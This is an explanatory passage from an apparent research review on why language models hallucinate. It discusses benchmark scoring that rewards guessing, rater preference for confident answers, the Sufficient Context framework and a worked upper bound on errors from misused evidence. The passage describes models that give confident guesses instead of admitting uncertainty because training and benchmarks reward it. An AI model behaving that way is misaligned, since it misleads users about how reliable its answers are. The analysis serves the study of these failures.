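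Missing facts can't explain every closed-book error. Dang and colleagues' models had stored many of the facts they got wrong, since a little more training brought the right answers back. Models can also learn common misconceptions from text that repeats them, and most of the wrong answers that RAUQ rated as reliable were such misconceptions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that doesn't know a fact answers anyway. During the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text, and errors are statistically inevitable where no pattern distinguishes true statements from false ones, as with a stranger's birthday. Later training and most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If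 a wrong answer instead lost one point, the same guess would average −0.8. Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertain responses.

Human feedback may add to this incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn to score confident answers higher.

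One objection is that changing the scoring can only replace wrong answers with refusals, not supply missing facts. In the comparison of Qwen3 variants on SimpleQA, the variant that attempted the fewest questions gave the fewest wrong answers but also the fewest right ones. The remedy also requires a model to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models judge their own reliability reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, whereas *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overconfident. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. If the proof is right, better scoring can't remove every error, but it doesn't establish how often errors must occur.

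Attention could still play a role under either explanation. A model may attend little to a name it rarely saw in training and, if it was trained to guess, may then produce a plausible but false answer. But attending more to the name wouldn't provide the missing fact, and rewarding the model for admitting uncertainty could prevent the false answer without changing how much it attends to the name.

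### An upper bound on the share of errors from leakage

Factual errors fall into three groups:

- **Closed-book errors:** the model had no supporting document.
- **Retrieval misses:** the model had documents, but they didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
- **Misused evidence:** the documents contained the answer, and the model still answered wrongly.

Attention can leak away from the answer only when the answer is in the context. This kind of leakage can therefore explain at most the share of errors in which the context contained the answer and the model still got it wrong.

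Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to distinguish failures to retrieve the needed information from failures to use it correctly. In *Sufficient Context*, they call a context sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. For example, a passage is sufficient to answer where Bob was born if it states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, but not if it states only that his mother was born there. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified contexts by this definition, it agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 test cases.

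By this measure, 55.4 percent of the questions in a sample from the multi-passage dataset MuSiQue had insufficient context. Attention leaking away from the answer can't explain errors on these questions. Leading models still answered 35 to 62 percent of questions with insufficient context correctly, presumably by combining partial information with stored knowledge. Otherwise, they tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer, especially on questions that required several facts.

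Joren and colleagues found that larger models, such as GPT-4o, did very well when the context was sufficient, while smaller ones, such as Gemma 2, often hallucinated or declined to answer. The upper bound therefore depends on the model as well as the documents. If a fraction $s$ of questions has sufficient context, and the model answers wrongly at rate $w_1$ with it and $w_2$ without it, the share of errors from misused evidence is

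$$\frac{s\,w_1}{s\,w_1+(1-s)\,w_2}.$$

The first two rows below use the measured $s$ for MuSiQue. The error rates, and the value of $s$ in the last row, are invented.

| Case | $s$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | All questions answered wrongly | Share of errors from misused evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 44.6% | 10% | 40% | 27% | 17% |
| Weaker model | 44.6% | 40% | 50% | 46% | 39% |
| Stronger model, better retrieval | 90% | 10% | 40% | 13% | 69% |

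Better retrieval reduces the total number of errors but raises the share that come from misused evidence, because it removes other errors. In each case, the upper bound on that share would halve if as many closed-book errors were added as there were errors already. No single upper bound therefore applies to factual errors in general, and the bound is zero for a system that never supplies documents.

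The share of errors caused by leakage must be smaller than the share attributed to misused evidence, since the latter includes errors with other causes. A model may read the evidence and then reason badly, or give a different answer that it learned in training. A context can also count as sufficient when the answer it states is false, so a model can be wrong because it read the context accurately.

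Labelling mistakes also inflate the number of errors that appear to be misused evidence. In the test cases, about 6.5 percent of the contexts that Gemini labelled sufficient were actually insufficient. With the stronger model's invented error rates, these contexts would account for about a fifth of those errors.

Two experiments from earlier sections suggest how much of this group of errors comes from the presence of other documents. In the 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B made 62 percent fewer errors with the answer document alone than with 19 other documents beside it. In the 2026 study by Mazuryk and colleagues, the 14 added random passages accounted for only about a tenth of Llama2's errors. These proportions include all the harm extra documents can do, whether through leakage or in other ways, such as reasoning from a misleading passage, but they exclude the effect of attention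 leaking from the answer to other words in the same document.

A long response can contain both the right answer and an invented detail. Most of the hallucinated tokens in Ogasa and Arase's question-answering test belonged to such details. The passages don't contain the information needed for these details, even when they answer the original question.
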